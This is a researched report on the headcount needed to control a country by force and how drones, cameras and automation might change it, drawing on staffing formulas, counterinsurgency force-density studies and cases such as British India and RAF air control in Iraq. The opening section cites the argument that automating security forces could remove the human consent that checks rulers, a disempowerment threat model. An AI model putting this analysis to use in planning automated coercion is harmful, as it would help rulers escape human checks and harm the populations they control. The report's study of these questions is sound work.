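# How Many People It Takes to Control a Country by Force, and How Automation Changes the Number

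## What makes up the headcount of a security force

A government that rules by force, or an army that occupies a foreign country, needs people to watch the population, guard buildings and roads, make arrests and fight armed resistance. These security forces include soldiers, paramilitaries, police, prison guards and intelligence staff, as well as the local auxiliaries whom occupiers often recruit. Their headcount is the number of people on the payroll, which is always much larger than the number on duty at any one moment. Planners have often estimated it by multiplying the number of inhabitants by a ratio of troops to population, known as force density. This ratio doesn't show what each person in the force does, so it is of little help in estimating how machines such as drones or cameras change the headcount. That estimate has to start with the separate tasks.

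The size of a security force matters politically as well as financially, because a government that needs many enforcers must keep their consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions little by little, treats this need as one of the things that tie a state to human values. A government cannot antagonise its police, intelligence services and military too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse orders, individually or as an organisation. Even totalitarian states, the paper points out, need human agents to staff their security apparatus. Automation would weaken both constraints. The argument is qualitative and gives no estimate of how small a force would have to become before these constraints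 failed. It is consistent with a modest cut in police numbers and with the claim that one person could rule with machines. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how many people the work still takes.

### The work of control

US Army manuals list much of that work. *ATP 3-07.5* (2012), on stability operations, in which troops try to establish order in a disrupted country, includes border control, identification, and protecting important people and facilities. *FM 3-19.4*, for military police, adds defending bases, internment, and "populace and resource control". *FM 3-06.11* includes patrols, checkpoints, roadblocks and civil disturbances. The Army wrote these manuals for its own troops, partly with peacekeeping in mind, and a secret police force working at home would surely make more use of informers and surveillance. But the tasks overlap enough to make a common list: finding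 opponents, guarding places, patrolling, dispersing crowds, stopping and searching people, arresting them, detaining them, fighting armed resistance, and supplying everyone who does this work.

These tasks have different staffing needs. Guarding and detention go on day and night, so their staffing depends fairly directly on the number of gates, towers and cell blocks. Patrols and searches can follow a timetable, with fewer people at quiet hours. Crowds and armed attacks come in bursts, so the force has to keep people ready who may spend most of the week waiting. Finding opponents takes no set number of people, because the work grows with the amount of material they have to look through.

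### From posts to payroll

A post is a place or duty that somebody must fill at a given moment, such as a gate, a patrol or a drone control station. The step from posts to payroll takes one line of arithmetic:

**headcount for a task = posts × people per post × relief factor × (1 + support staff per front-line worker)**

The formula is this report's own way of calculating headcount. It combines a staffing method from American jails with a ratio that military historians use, and its results are only as reliable as its inputs.

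The relief factor is the number of people a force must employ to keep one person on a post. A week has 168 hours, so a post that never closes would take 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts even if nobody ever fell ill or went on holiday. *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails* (Liebert and Miller, 2001), a guide for the US National Institute of Corrections, also accounts for absences. In its sample calculation, one class of staff is contracted for 2,086 hours a year (40 a week) but loses 379 of them: 111 to vacation, 179 to time off in return for overtime, 59 to sick leave, 24 to training and 6 to personal leave. That leaves 1,707 hours of work. The post needs 8,760 hours a year, so the relief factor is about 5.1. It would be exactly 5 if staff worked 1,752 hours a year and nearly 5.5 if they worked 1,600. Five is therefore a reasonable round number for any post that never closes.

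The factor is too high for posts that close. Liebert and Miller calculate a factor of 1.55 for a post that is open ten hours a day, five days a week. A force in a crisis can also cancel leave and lengthen shifts. Two people working twelve hours each, seven days a week, can cover a post around the clock for as long as they can keep it up. Over longer periods the factor tends to be too low, because planners forget absences. Liebert and Miller's examples include long-term disability, jury duty and the time it takes to fill a vacancy. Miller, Hart and Wetzel report in *Jail Staffing* that some American agencies have more than 30 percent of their positions empty, and that some have fewer than half the employees their own procedures call for. The formula therefore gives the number of people a task needs, and a real force may have fewer.

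The number of people needed per post depends on emergencies as well as routine work. Liebert and Miller explain that a jail must have other staff close at hand whenever an officer has to deal with an incident, and must always have enough people on duty to evacuate the building. Because the crew must be large enough for the worst moment, some of its members will seem to have little to do for most of the shift. A machine that takes over the routine part of a guard's duty therefore does not necessarily release the guard, who may be there mainly for emergencies.

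Besides the people on posts, a security force needs support staff for maintenance, supply, command, communications and analysis. Soldiers call the ratio of fighters to support staff the "tooth-to-tail ratio". *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath, 2007) traced it through US Army deployments from the First World War to Iraq and found that combat troops had made up between 25 and 39 percent of the force since 1941, or 1.6 to 3 support staff for every fighter. The lowest share of fighters, in Iraq in 2005, appears only when civilian contractors and the supporting base in Kuwait are counted, and leaving them out would understate the support the army needed. Even these figures may understate support, since units often give combat soldiers other duties while still listing them as fighters. However, an expeditionary army has to bring its own kitchens, workshops and beds. Police who sleep at home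 and buy fuel locally can probably manage with far fewer support staff.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government runs 1,000 checkpoints around the clock with 6 people at each, so 6,000 people are on duty at any moment. With a relief factor of 5, it needs 30,000 employees to staff the checkpoints. Adding 0.5 support staff per employee brings the total to 45,000, which is 7.5 times the number on duty.

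Suppose the government now buys scanners and cameras that let 3 people do the work of 6. The equipment needs technicians, network staff and people to follow up its alarms, so support staff rise from 0.5 to 1.0 per front-line worker. The total becomes 1,000 × 3 × 5 × 2, or 30,000. The crew at each checkpoint has fallen by half, but the total headcount has fallen by only a third.

The result is sensitive to the support ratio. If the ratio had risen to 2.0, the headcount would have returned to 45,000, eliminating the saving. If the original force had had even the lowest support ratio in McGrath's range since 1941, it would have numbered 78,000 before it bought any scanners.

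### What a machine can do to the number

A machine can affect headcount in four ways. It can remove a post, reduce the number of people each post needs, move people from the front to the support tail, or only reduce exposure (keep people out of danger without reducing how many the task needs). The table applies each to the same invented checkpoints. Real equipment usually combines these effects, as the scanners did.

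| Effect | Change to the checkpoint force | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1,000 posts, 6 people each, 0.5 support staff per worker | 45,000 |
| Removes posts | 800 posts remain | 36,000 |
| Cuts people per post | 3 people each, support ratio unchanged | 22,500 |
| Moves people to the tail | 3 people each, support ratio rises to 2.0 | 45,000 |
| Only reduces exposure | 6 people per post, all working from a distance | 45,000 |

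Motion detectors and buried sensors can reduce the need for guard posts and towers around a jail, according to Liebert and Miller. In the same workbook, they warn that "technology rarely reduces staffing needs", tell managers to beware of salespeople who promise staff savings, and note that US courts have accepted closed-circuit television only as a supplement to staff. Both pieces of advice can hold because a guard in a tower mostly watches, which a sensor can do, while an officer inside a cell block also has to talk to people and step in, which a camera cannot do. The warning dates from 2001, when a camera was of little use unless somebody looked at the screen. Software has since taken over some of that work, but the need for someone to step in has changed much less.

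Growth in the tail is harder to see because it happens in workshops and offices far from the post. McGrath notes that the M1 tank needed three times as much fuel as the M60 it replaced, and somebody had to deliver that fuel. But the number of support staff does not grow in proportion to such demand. Between 1970 and 1991, the share of logistics troops rose by only about 5 percent, while weapons became much more complex and the stocks of spare parts they required grew by a fifth.

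### Remote operation and autonomy

An uncrewed system is a vehicle, aircraft or vessel with nobody on board, though someone may be steering it remotely. The US Air Force's definition of an unmanned aircraft covers flight "under remote control or autonomous programming", according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Which of the two is used largely determines the effect on headcount. Under remote operation, a person still controls the machine, from a safer place. Autonomy means the machine carries out part of the task, such as navigating or keeping a camera on a moving car, without a person directing it.

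Air Force staffing figures show that remote operation alone does little to reduce headcount. GAO's *Air Force RPA Pilots*, a 2014 audit covering pilots of remotely piloted aircraft (RPA), gives a planning figure of 10 pilots to keep one Predator drone on patrol for 24 hours. An internal study had recommended 9, but the Air Force stayed with 10. Each crew also has a sensor operator, who works the cameras, so 10 crews come to 20 people, not counting mechanics. The Air Force put its total need for the 65 patrols required by the Secretary of Defense at 1,600 to 1,650 pilots, including those in command and staff jobs, or about 25 pilots per patrol.

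The Air Force struggled to find enough drone crews. In September 2019 it had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 authorised positions and 919 sensor operators for 1,277, according to GAO.

Remote operation did change where these people worked. A small crew overseas launches and lands the aircraft, while another crew at a base in the United States flies the rest of the mission over a data link. Fewer people deploy abroad, and the pilots are out of reach of enemy fire. The people who no longer deploy are still on the payroll, although a count of soldiers near the fighting would show a large reduction. The dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe also remains, since a pilot in Nevada can refuse an order just as a pilot in a cockpit can.

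Autonomy is more likely to reduce the headcount, but only if the work it leaves at a post can go to someone who already has another job, or if it leaves no work at all. If a drone can fly its route and needs a person only now and then, one operator may be able to run several at once; the number of machines per operator is called fan-out. But a drone that flies itself may still need someone to interpret its pictures, and a supply robot that finds its own way may still need someone to load it. If no one else can take on the remaining work, the post still needs a person, even if the machine does half the job.

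## Troops and police per thousand inhabitants

Estimating how many people automation could replace requires knowing how many were needed without it. Military planners usually express this as a force density, the number of troops and police per 1,000 inhabitants, and the figure they quote most often is 20. That figure appeared in a US Army manual in 2006 but not in the next edition. The evidence for it was always weak, and later statistical work suggests that adding people helps a government somewhat, but that there is no threshold at 20.

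### Counting inhabitants instead of insurgents

An older method based the size of the force on the number of insurgents. Planners assumed that a government needed 10 or 15 people for every insurgent, a figure known as a tie-down ratio. David Galula, a French theorist of counterinsurgency, thought France was bound to lose in Indochina because it never reached ten to one. Two British veterans of the war against guerrillas in Malaya (1948–1960) rejected such ratios. Richard Clutterbuck called them "a dangerous illusion", and Sir Robert Thompson said that a journalist had made up the rule, according to Woodford (2016) in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*.

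James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the best-known case for basing the size of a force on the number of inhabitants. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argued that a force restoring order must protect people where they live, control their movements and cut off any help they might give the insurgents. That takes guards, patrols and checkpoints in every town, whether there are 500 guerrillas in the hills or 5,000. More of the force therefore keeps order than chases fighters. Quinlivan limited the argument to conflicts where insurgents have not yet formed large mobile units, presumably because a government facing such units also needs an army to match them.

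Population is also a more practical measure, because a planner can look it up years in advance, but nobody can know how many insurgents a country will have. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, points out that the number of insurgents is hard to establish even afterwards. It's unclear, for instance, whether to count a teenager paid to bury one bomb, or women who smuggle supplies. When Kneece and colleagues compared the insurgent numbers used by an American and a British government research group, they differed by a factor of two in half the cases.

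Planners could also base troop numbers on land area. T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who fought alongside the Arab revolt against the Ottoman Empire, did this in *Seven Pillars of Wisdom*. He allowed one fortified post of at least 20 men for every four square miles and concluded that the Turks would need 600,000 men, far more than they had. The method makes sense for an army that has to hold desert and railway line, but it has done badly as a general rule. Kneece and colleagues found no link between the size of the territory and the outcome of campaigns.

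### The cases behind the number

Quinlivan's article compares ordinary policing with six operations.

| Case | Security forces | Inhabitants | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US police, 1993 | sworn officers only | whole country | 2.3 |
| US Constabulary, occupied Germany | one per 450 Germans | most of the American zone | 2.2 |
| United Nations force, Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
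| Indian forces, Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US forces, Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| British-led forces, Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| British forces and police, Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

The two lowest military figures are the same, but the forces were in very different positions. The Constabulary replaced nine divisions that had occupied the American zone just after the surrender, and it had to do little more than keep public order and suppress the black market. Quinlivan judged it entirely adequate. The United Nations force in Cambodia had no presence outside the large towns and could not plausibly coerce anyone. The table omits the roughly 60,000 Cambodian police it supervised, who would have raised the density to nearly 9 per thousand.

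The density for Malaya depends even more on who counts as a member of the force. The 111,000 include regular soldiers, police and full-time special constables, but not the 210,000 members of the Home Guard, many of whom were unarmed or inactive at any given time. Adding them all would raise the density from 20 to 58 per thousand. Occupiers and governments often rely on local part-timers, so a density means little unless the reader knows whether it includes them.

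The Indian campaign in Punjab suggests that brutality does not remove the need for a large force. Human rights groups documented hundreds of disappearances and summary executions there, but the government still needed 115,000 people because the insurgents had some popular support.

Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and argued that sufficient forces were necessary for success, without claiming that they guaranteed it. The article doesn't set a minimum of 20 per 1,000, although later writers, including Woodford, credit Quinlivan with finding that success required that many. Only two of the cases reach that level, and Britain ran both. Colonial and wartime rulers have held some countries with far fewer troops and police per inhabitant.

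These figures include support staff and people who are off duty. With the relief factor and support ratio from the earlier checkpoint example, a force of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants can keep fewer than 3 per 1,000 at their posts around the clock, or just under 7 if it switches to two twelve-hour shifts a day.

### Rotation

A foreign army has to send its soldiers home from time to time, which makes an occupation much more expensive in people than the density implies. Suppose that a share *f* of an army is deployed at any moment and that everyone takes turns. Each soldier then spends a share *f* of the time deployed. A six-month tour with one-fifth of the army deployed must therefore be one-fifth of a 30-month cycle, which leaves 24 months at home. In general:

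**time between tours = tour length × (1 − *f*) / *f***

Quinlivan graphs the relationship, and the values in the article fit this formula. When a fifth of the force is deployed, units on four-month tours have 16 months between tours. When a third is deployed, they have 8 months, and units on six-month tours have 12. Units have to use that time to recover, retrain for ordinary war and then prepare for the next deployment. Quinlivan expected the shorter intervals to damage training and family life, and he expected experienced soldiers to leave.

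Quinlivan estimated that holding even a single city of one million with a force of more than 10 per 1,000 inhabitants could take about a quarter of the regular infantry battalions that the US Army had in 1995. With six-month tours, every infantry soldier would have served there within two years.

The formula can also be used to calculate how large an army an occupation requires. If soldiers get 24 months at home between six-month tours, the army needs five soldiers in total for each one deployed. An occupier that maintained a density of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants using only its own soldiers would need 100 per 1,000 in the rotation, although it could still use those at home in an emergency. A government that rules its own country avoids most of this extra requirement because its forces already live there.

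Remote operation therefore helps an occupier more than a domestic ruler. When a job moves from a base abroad to one at home, as most US drone work did, it still needs a crew, but the army no longer has to send out a replacement every few months. A machine that eliminates the deployed job could free up to five soldiers.

### Into the manual and out again

Quinlivan returned to the subject before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. At 20 per 1,000, Iraq, with 25 million people, would need 500,000 foreign troops. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the number would be "several hundred thousand". Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called that "wildly off the mark". After the occupation led to chaos and then an insurgency, many concluded that Quinlivan and Shinseki had been right.

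In December 2006 the Army and the Marine Corps published a new counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24. The manual rejected tie-down ratios and said that most recommendations fell between 20 and 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents, with 20 "often considered the minimum". It did not say whose recommendations these were, and it noted that any fixed ratio depended on the situation. The writers told Kneece and colleagues that they had needed some benchmark but thought the research too uncertain for a firmer endorsement. Journalists, politicians and analysts mostly ignored the caveats and treated 20 as an official requirement.

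The manual also changed what the ratio measures. Quinlivan divided the security forces by the population of the whole country, whereas FM 3-24 counts only the residents of the area of operations, where the force is fighting the insurgency. Kneece and colleagues, for example, excluded the Malay majority from the calculation for Malaya because the insurgents had almost no influence among them, which left 2.8 million people. At 20 per 1,000, that population would require a force of 56,000, about half the number Quinlivan counted for Malaya.

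During the 2007 troop surge, the density across Iraq reached almost exactly 20 per thousand inhabitants and violence fell, which for a time seemed to support the rule. However, the Iraqi army and police made up between half and three-quarters of that total. Williams (2014), in *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, adds that the surge would probably have failed without the Sunni tribes that changed sides and the ceasefire declared by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr.

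The number soon disappeared from US doctrine. According to Woodford in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency*, a 2009 joint manual for all the US armed services kept force density as a measure but left out the figure of 20, and the revisions of 2013 and 2014 contained neither force density nor the tie-down ratio. The 2014 revision was the US Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies*, which replaced the 2006 manual. Woodford thinks new statistical studies were the likely reason for the changes.

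### Testing the rule

Kneece and colleagues gave the rule its best support. They took 41 campaigns since the Second World War from a database built for the Army and calculated the peak density in each area of operations. Of the 25 campaigns with more than 20 per 1,000, the government side lost 4. Of the 16 below that level it lost 10. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some quantity. With *D* for density, their result was:

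**probability of not losing = 1 / (1 + e^(0.77 − 0.047*D*))**

This gives a government a 50 percent chance of winning at about 16 per 1,000, 54 percent at 20, and 75 percent at 40. The chance rises smoothly, with no sudden improvement at 20, where a government would still lose almost half the time.

The result is also fragile, as the researchers emphasise. It depends on using the population of the area of operations, counting indecisive outcomes as successes, and classing as indecisive five campaigns that many others call defeats. Reversing any of these choices makes the relationship statistically insignificant. Density was also not significant when the researchers tested for outright victory instead of the absence of defeat.

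Estimates of how many people it takes to control a country depend heavily on how success is defined. Algeria appears in the study as a campaign that France did not lose, at 57 per 1,000, because French forces had largely beaten the insurgents before France decided to leave. Vietnam between 1965 and 1973 is in the same group, at 63. This classification is defensible as a judgement of what the soldiers achieved, but a ruler who wants to stay in power would hardly regard Algeria as a success. Cases like these are part of the reason high densities look effective.

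In 2011, Jeffrey Friedman published a much larger study in *Security Studies*, covering 171 campaigns since the First World War. Density within the area of operations correlated with success, but Woodford reports that Friedman found no empirical support for 20 per 1,000 as a benchmark.

Friedman also found that numbers had a small effect. A force of 80 per 1,000 was less than twice as likely to succeed as a force of 8 per 1,000. According to Woodford, raising the density from 5 to 80 per 1,000 in Friedman's model increased the probability of success by less than 15 percent. Over the same range, the probability given by the formula from Kneece and colleagues rises from 37 to 95 percent. Friedman's estimate seems the better guide because it draws on four times as many campaigns and a wider range of statistical tests. If it is right, a government gains little from even a very large increase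 in its forces and may lose little from a moderate cut.

The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies military history with statistics, analysed 83 of the 109 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations it had collected and found no correlation between density and outcome. The outcome did correlate with the discredited tie-down ratio. Woodford reports in the institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* that governments with more than ten people per insurgent nearly always won, while those with two or fewer usually lost. The insurgents' cause made a large difference. Against broadly popular movements, governments lost every time they had five people per insurgent or fewer, and won three-quarters of the time with ten or more. The ratio had little effect against movements with a narrow political base.

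This supports tie-down ratios less than it seems to. A winning government often has a high ratio because its opponents have deserted or gone home, in which case the ratio is partly a result of success. Density may have the opposite problem, because governments tend to send the most people where they are in the most trouble, which would make large forces look less useful than they are. None of these studies can fully separate the effect of the numbers from governments' reasons for choosing them.

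### Why the results differ

The researchers often counted different things. Some included peacekeeping, and others only insurgencies with heavy fighting. For Northern Ireland, Quinlivan gives 20 per 1,000, while the database that Kneece and colleagues used gives 31.5, or 64.5 when they leave the Protestant majority out of the population. Woodford notes that most studies used the highest annual total as the size of the force, so a single year, possibly the most desperate, represents a war of ten or twenty years. A British study used median annual strengths instead, but it tested the ratio of troops to insurgents rather than to inhabitants. It found that even a hundred troops per insurgent gave only a 77 percent chance of success.

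Disagreement about who won is probably the main cause. Kneece and colleagues compared 36 campaigns that at least four of five research groups had scored as a win, a loss or something in between. All the groups agreed on only 11. With so few campaigns, changing the scores of a handful can create or eliminate a statistical relationship.

Researchers also disagree about the quality of the insurgent numbers. Kneece and colleagues consider them too unreliable for statistical analysis. Woodford disagrees in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016), citing a colleague, Christopher Lawrence, who puts the likely error at about 50 percent and reports that random errors of this size barely change the results. Woodford has ties to the institute, whose findings depend on those numbers, but the reply is fair for random errors. It is weaker if governments consistently overestimate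 or underestimate how many insurgents they face.

Proposals for a minimum density vary just as widely. According to Kneece and colleagues, McGrath's 2006 study of troop density, *Boots on the Ground*, and a RAND team led by James Dobbins both arrived at figures in the low teens. A 2009 study at the Army's analysis centre put the minimum at 2.8, rising with the level of violence.

Part of the variation comes from mixing foreign armies with governments fighting at home. Williams separated them, using the same 41 campaigns and scoring as Kneece and colleagues, and counted colonial wars as foreign. Domestic campaigns had a 50 percent chance of success at 11.9 per 1,000 and a 75 percent chance at 22.6. Foreign and colonial campaigns needed 25.3 and 68.2 for the same chances. Outsiders probably need more people because they often don't speak the language and local people are less willing to inform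 for them. The domestic figures are more relevant to a government controlling its own population.

Williams also found that foreign forces relying on coercion needed more people than those trying to win the population over. For a 75 percent chance of success, they needed 70.8 per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 54. This fits the Punjab case, but the samples are very small. For an even chance, the figures were 24.3 and 16.6, both below the 25.3 for all foreign campaigns together, presumably because the combined figure includes the only other foreign campaigns in the set, two French defeats in Indochina and Tunisia.

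### Applying the ratios to automated forces

Historical densities show how many people governments deployed, which may be more than they needed. Kneece and colleagues fitted a straight line relating force size to population in 30 campaigns that the government side did not lose. To use the line for planning, they had to assume that each force had been the right size. The line gives a force of about 48,000 people plus 22 for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 38 per 1,000 in an area of 3 million people and 27 per 1,000 in one of 10 million. If this pattern is not an accident of the sample, a single density for all countries overstates the force that large ones need.

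It would be even riskier to use these results for a force far smaller than those in the data. At a density of zero, the probability formula still gives a 32 percent chance of not losing, although a government with no security forces would control nothing. The formula describes campaigns that governments fought with thousands of people, so it cannot be used to estimate how far machines could reduce the number of people before control failed.

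A density also counts people without counting their equipment. Under the 2009 joint manual, planners were to include supporting elements and take account of their "technological sophistication", but the passage gives no method for doing this, such as a rule for converting a camera network or a drone into a number of guards. Tie-down ratios have the same gap. An army with thousands of drones and an army with none would have the same ratio if they had the same number of soldiers against the same number of insurgents. Analysts still use these ratios. In July 2026 Douglas Samuelson argued in RealClearDefense that the United States and Israel had nowhere near the ten to one that success seemed to require. The Dupuy Institute's *Estimating Insurgent Force Size* gives a range of four to one to ten to one from its own research, depending on the insurgents' cause.

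How far machines would lower the density of troops and police depends on which jobs they take over. In Malaya, the force of 111,000 consisted of 71,000 police and special constables and about 40,000 regular soldiers. If machines had let the British halve the number of soldiers without adding support staff, the density would have fallen only from 20 to between 16 and 17 per thousand inhabitants. A larger reduction would have required machines that could do the work of the police.

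## Small forces that have held large populations

Long before computers or drones, rulers sometimes controlled large populations with far fewer than 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. British India had about 1.4 per 1,000 around 1930, and most of those were Indians. In such cases, rulers usually needed fewer of their own people because they got local people to do the work. British rule in Iraq in the 1920s is more relevant to automation, because the government set out to replace a garrison with bomber aircraft. The aircraft made a smaller force possible, but they replaced far fewer people than their supporters' figures suggested.

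### British India

In April 1930 there were about 59,700 British soldiers in India, according to Hansard (5 May 1930), the official record of Parliament. Very few of the police were British. Hansard's *Police Force* lists 564 Europeans among the senior officers of the civil police in 1929, and 88 European officers in the military police in 1927. India had close to 300 million inhabitants, according to a rough figure in Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service*. There were therefore about 0.2 British soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, or one for every 5,000.

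Including the Indians makes the density seven times as high. The army had 2.4 Indian soldiers for each British one, according to a government statement in Hansard (26 May 1930), which implies about 143,000 Indian soldiers. The civil and military police had an authorised strength of about 220,000. The total, including the British, is about 424,000 people, or 1.4 per 1,000 inhabitants. The population figure is approximate, but an error of 50 million either way would still leave the result between 1.2 and 1.7. This is lower than the density of American police in 1993, and part of the army was there to defend the north-western frontier. With the relief factor and support ratio from the checkpoint example, such a force could keep about one person on duty for every 5,300 inhabitants, which is too few to watch anybody closely.

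The count leaves out a good deal of local help. The police figures exclude village headmen and watchmen, who reported crimes, and the forces of the princely states, whose Indian rulers governed under British supervision. There were 688 of these states in the 1890s, according to *Britain in India, 1858–1947*, and the most populous, Hyderabad, had nearly ten million people. The British mostly supervised, with roughly one senior European officer for every 350 civil policemen. The Indian Civil Service, which ran the administration, had 843 Europeans and 465 Indians in 1932, according to government figures in Hansard (26 June 1933).

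Indian soldiers might mutiny, so some of the British troops in India were there partly to guard against them. After the mutiny of 1857, a commission set a rule that the Bengal Army should have one British soldier for every two Indians. Under a fixed ratio, Britain could not recruit more Indians without also sending more British soldiers. By 1930 the government no longer followed a fixed ratio, but the actual ratio had not changed much.

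### Occupied Denmark

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 and left the Danish government in charge of domestic affairs, including the courts and the police, until 1943, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Historians at Aarhus University note that when Germany asked Denmark to ban the Communist Party in 1941, the Danish police detained hundreds of the party's leading members, many more than the Germans had specified.

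A force density for Denmark would mean little. Many of the German soldiers were there because of the war with Britain, not to control Danes, so counting them all would greatly overstate the labour the occupation required. Leaving them all out would ignore the soldiers who could back up the Danish police. But events in 1943 give some idea of how much work the Danes had been doing.

That August, after strikes and sabotage, the Danish government refused German demands and stopped functioning. Arrests and executions became more common, according to the National Museum of Denmark. *Wie die Made im Speck*, a study of the police in the port of Esbjerg, reports that by September the Germans no longer trusted the Danish police to solve cases of sabotage and spying, and the Gestapo took these over. On 8 September Werner Best, Germany's chief representative, asked for police reinforcements. Even then,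 the Germans had to rely on the heads of the Danish ministries to keep the administration running, according to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team.

This fits the idea that local cooperation had kept the number of German police down. It is not a clean test, because the Germans took on a new task at the same time as they lost much of their local help. Best wanted the reinforcements in order to deport Denmark's Jews, a task the Danish police had never had.

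### Aircraft in place of a garrison

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War and then governed it under a League of Nations mandate. The country had no reliable census, but its population was roughly 3 million. When a rebellion began in 1920, Britain had 60,200 troops there, according to Corum's *Air Control*. That was about 20 per 1,000 people, the density that planners later treated as a minimum, and the troops could barely hold on. Rebels surrounded small garrisons and wiped them out. Britain sent another 19 battalions, mostly Indian, and spent £40 million putting the rebellion down.

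The Royal Air Force (RAF), a new service that the army and navy wanted to abolish, offered to hold Iraq for much less money. It took command of all forces there on 1 October 1922. Its method, which it called air control, replaced punitive expeditions with bombing. On a punitive expedition, a column of soldiers marched to a village that had defied the government, burned houses and destroyed crops. With aircraft, a small number of people could do the same damage. RAF staff wrote in a draft manual that within 45 minutes four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village and kill or injure a third of its inhabitants.

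The figures below come from Hansard's *Iraq Armed Forces Cost*. The British battalions include Indian troops and locally recruited soldiers, called levies. Costs are for the financial year beginning on the date shown.

| 1 April | RAF squadrons | British infantry battalions | Armoured-car units | Iraqi Army battalions | Cost to Britain (£ million) | Cost to Iraq (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
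| 1921 | 5 | 43 | none | not listed | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| 1922 | 8 | 15 | none | 3 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| 1923 | 8 | 13 | 4 companies | 3 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 1924 | 8 | 8 | 4 companies | 4 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 1925 | 8 | 8 | 3 companies | 6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1927 | 5 | 5 | 8 sections | 7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 5 | 2 | 6 sections | 7 | not available | not available |

Defenders of the policy had an impressive case. Winston Churchill, then Colonial Secretary, called air power the great factor in the reductions (Hansard, 9 March 1922). He said that the mere sight of aircraft had repeatedly prevented disorder, and that troops no longer had to hold long supply lines or send out small parties that rebels could ambush. William Leach, a minister three governments later, read out a dispatch from the High Commissioner in Baghdad that called the RAF "the main factor in the pacification of the country" (Hansard, 11 March 1924).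 Leach added that two aircraft had made two raiding tribes in Aden surrender within a day. In 1929 the Otago Daily Times, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that five squadrons had replaced 33 battalions at less than a tenth of the cost.

### How much of the saving was due to aircraft

The timing of the cuts weakens this claim. The force on the British side shrank by 41 battalions between 1921 and 1929, and 28 of them had gone by April 1922, six months before the RAF took command. Army spending on Iraq also fell early, from £37.1 million in 1920–21 to £19.3 million in 1921–22 (Hansard, 2 March 1926). A supporter could fairly answer that three more squadrons had arrived by then, and that ministers felt able to withdraw troops because they expected aircraft to replace them. But the garrison of 1921 was unusually large, since it included reinforcements sent during the rebellion, and Britain had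 been demobilising since 1919. By Churchill's own figures, the combined force in Iraq and Palestine fell from 99 battalions in April 1919 to about 70 the following year, before there was any air scheme.

April 1922 is a better starting point. Britain then had 15 battalions in Iraq and the Iraqi Army had 3. The combined total fell from 18 to 12 by 1924 and to 9 by 1929, a drop of a third in two years and half in seven. By contrast, the British figures alone show a fall of 95 percent from their 1921 peak. Some of the later reduction probably had nothing to do with aircraft. Churchill had kept troops at Mosul because of the threat from Turkey, which gave up its claim to the area in 1926. The RAF also shrank, from eight squadrons to five.

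Battalions are also a poor measure of headcount. The government reported in Hansard (11 July 1922) that the army in Iraq had 7,776 fighting troops in June 1922. It also had about 4,100 staff and administrative troops and 7,107 Indian followers and labourers. Together, these 19,000 people came to just over 6 per 1,000 inhabitants. Corum puts the local levies and police at 15,000, which raises the density to 11 per 1,000. Counting the airmen would raise it further. Britain was later able to send many of its own soldiers home, but the 15,000 local people alone came to 5 per 1,000, more than three times the combined density of British and Indian forces in India.

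The squadrons also needed people on the ground. In January 1924 an aircraft depot, a hospital, supply depots and a petrol dump supported them, according to Air of Authority's *Iraq Command*. When an MP asked why the air force could not defend its own aerodromes, Churchill said it was better to keep some soldiers for that. The civil government was also bigger than one would guess from the air scheme. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the invasion of 2003, counted almost 3,000 British officials in the country in 1922. Not all of them did security work, but the RAF could hardly have run the country without them.

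Spending is an even worse guide to the number of people involved. Iraq's costs tripled between 1921 and 1927 as it built up its own army, so the combined British and Iraqi bill fell by 85 percent, not 90. More importantly, a local soldier usually costs an empire much less than a British one, so the bill can fall sharply while the number of people on the payroll hardly changes.

### What bombing could not do

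Corum accepts that aircraft alone could deal with small matters such as cattle raids and attacks on caravans. But the effect often wore off within a year or two, and any larger rebellion needed ground troops. The RAF bombed Sulaimaniya, the capital of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, for several months without noticeably affecting his followers' morale. His followers learned to camouflage their camps and move at night. Driving Mahmud into exile took three years of combined air and ground operations. In 1931–32, the government used three battalions, an artillery battery and 200 police, with aircraft in support, against another Kurdish leader.

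The army did not try air policing against the Arab revolt in Palestine in 1936–39, much of which took place in towns. Arthur Harris, who commanded the RAF there, suggested dropping a large bomb on every village that "speaks out of turn". The army refused, sent thousands of soldiers and used aircraft mainly to protect convoys. Gray (2011), in *RAF Air Policing over Iraq*, is more sympathetic to the RAF, but agrees that it needed ground forces and political officers who knew local conditions. Gray argues that the RAF claimed only that it should lead such operations, and that later enthusiasts turned this into a claim that it could act alone.

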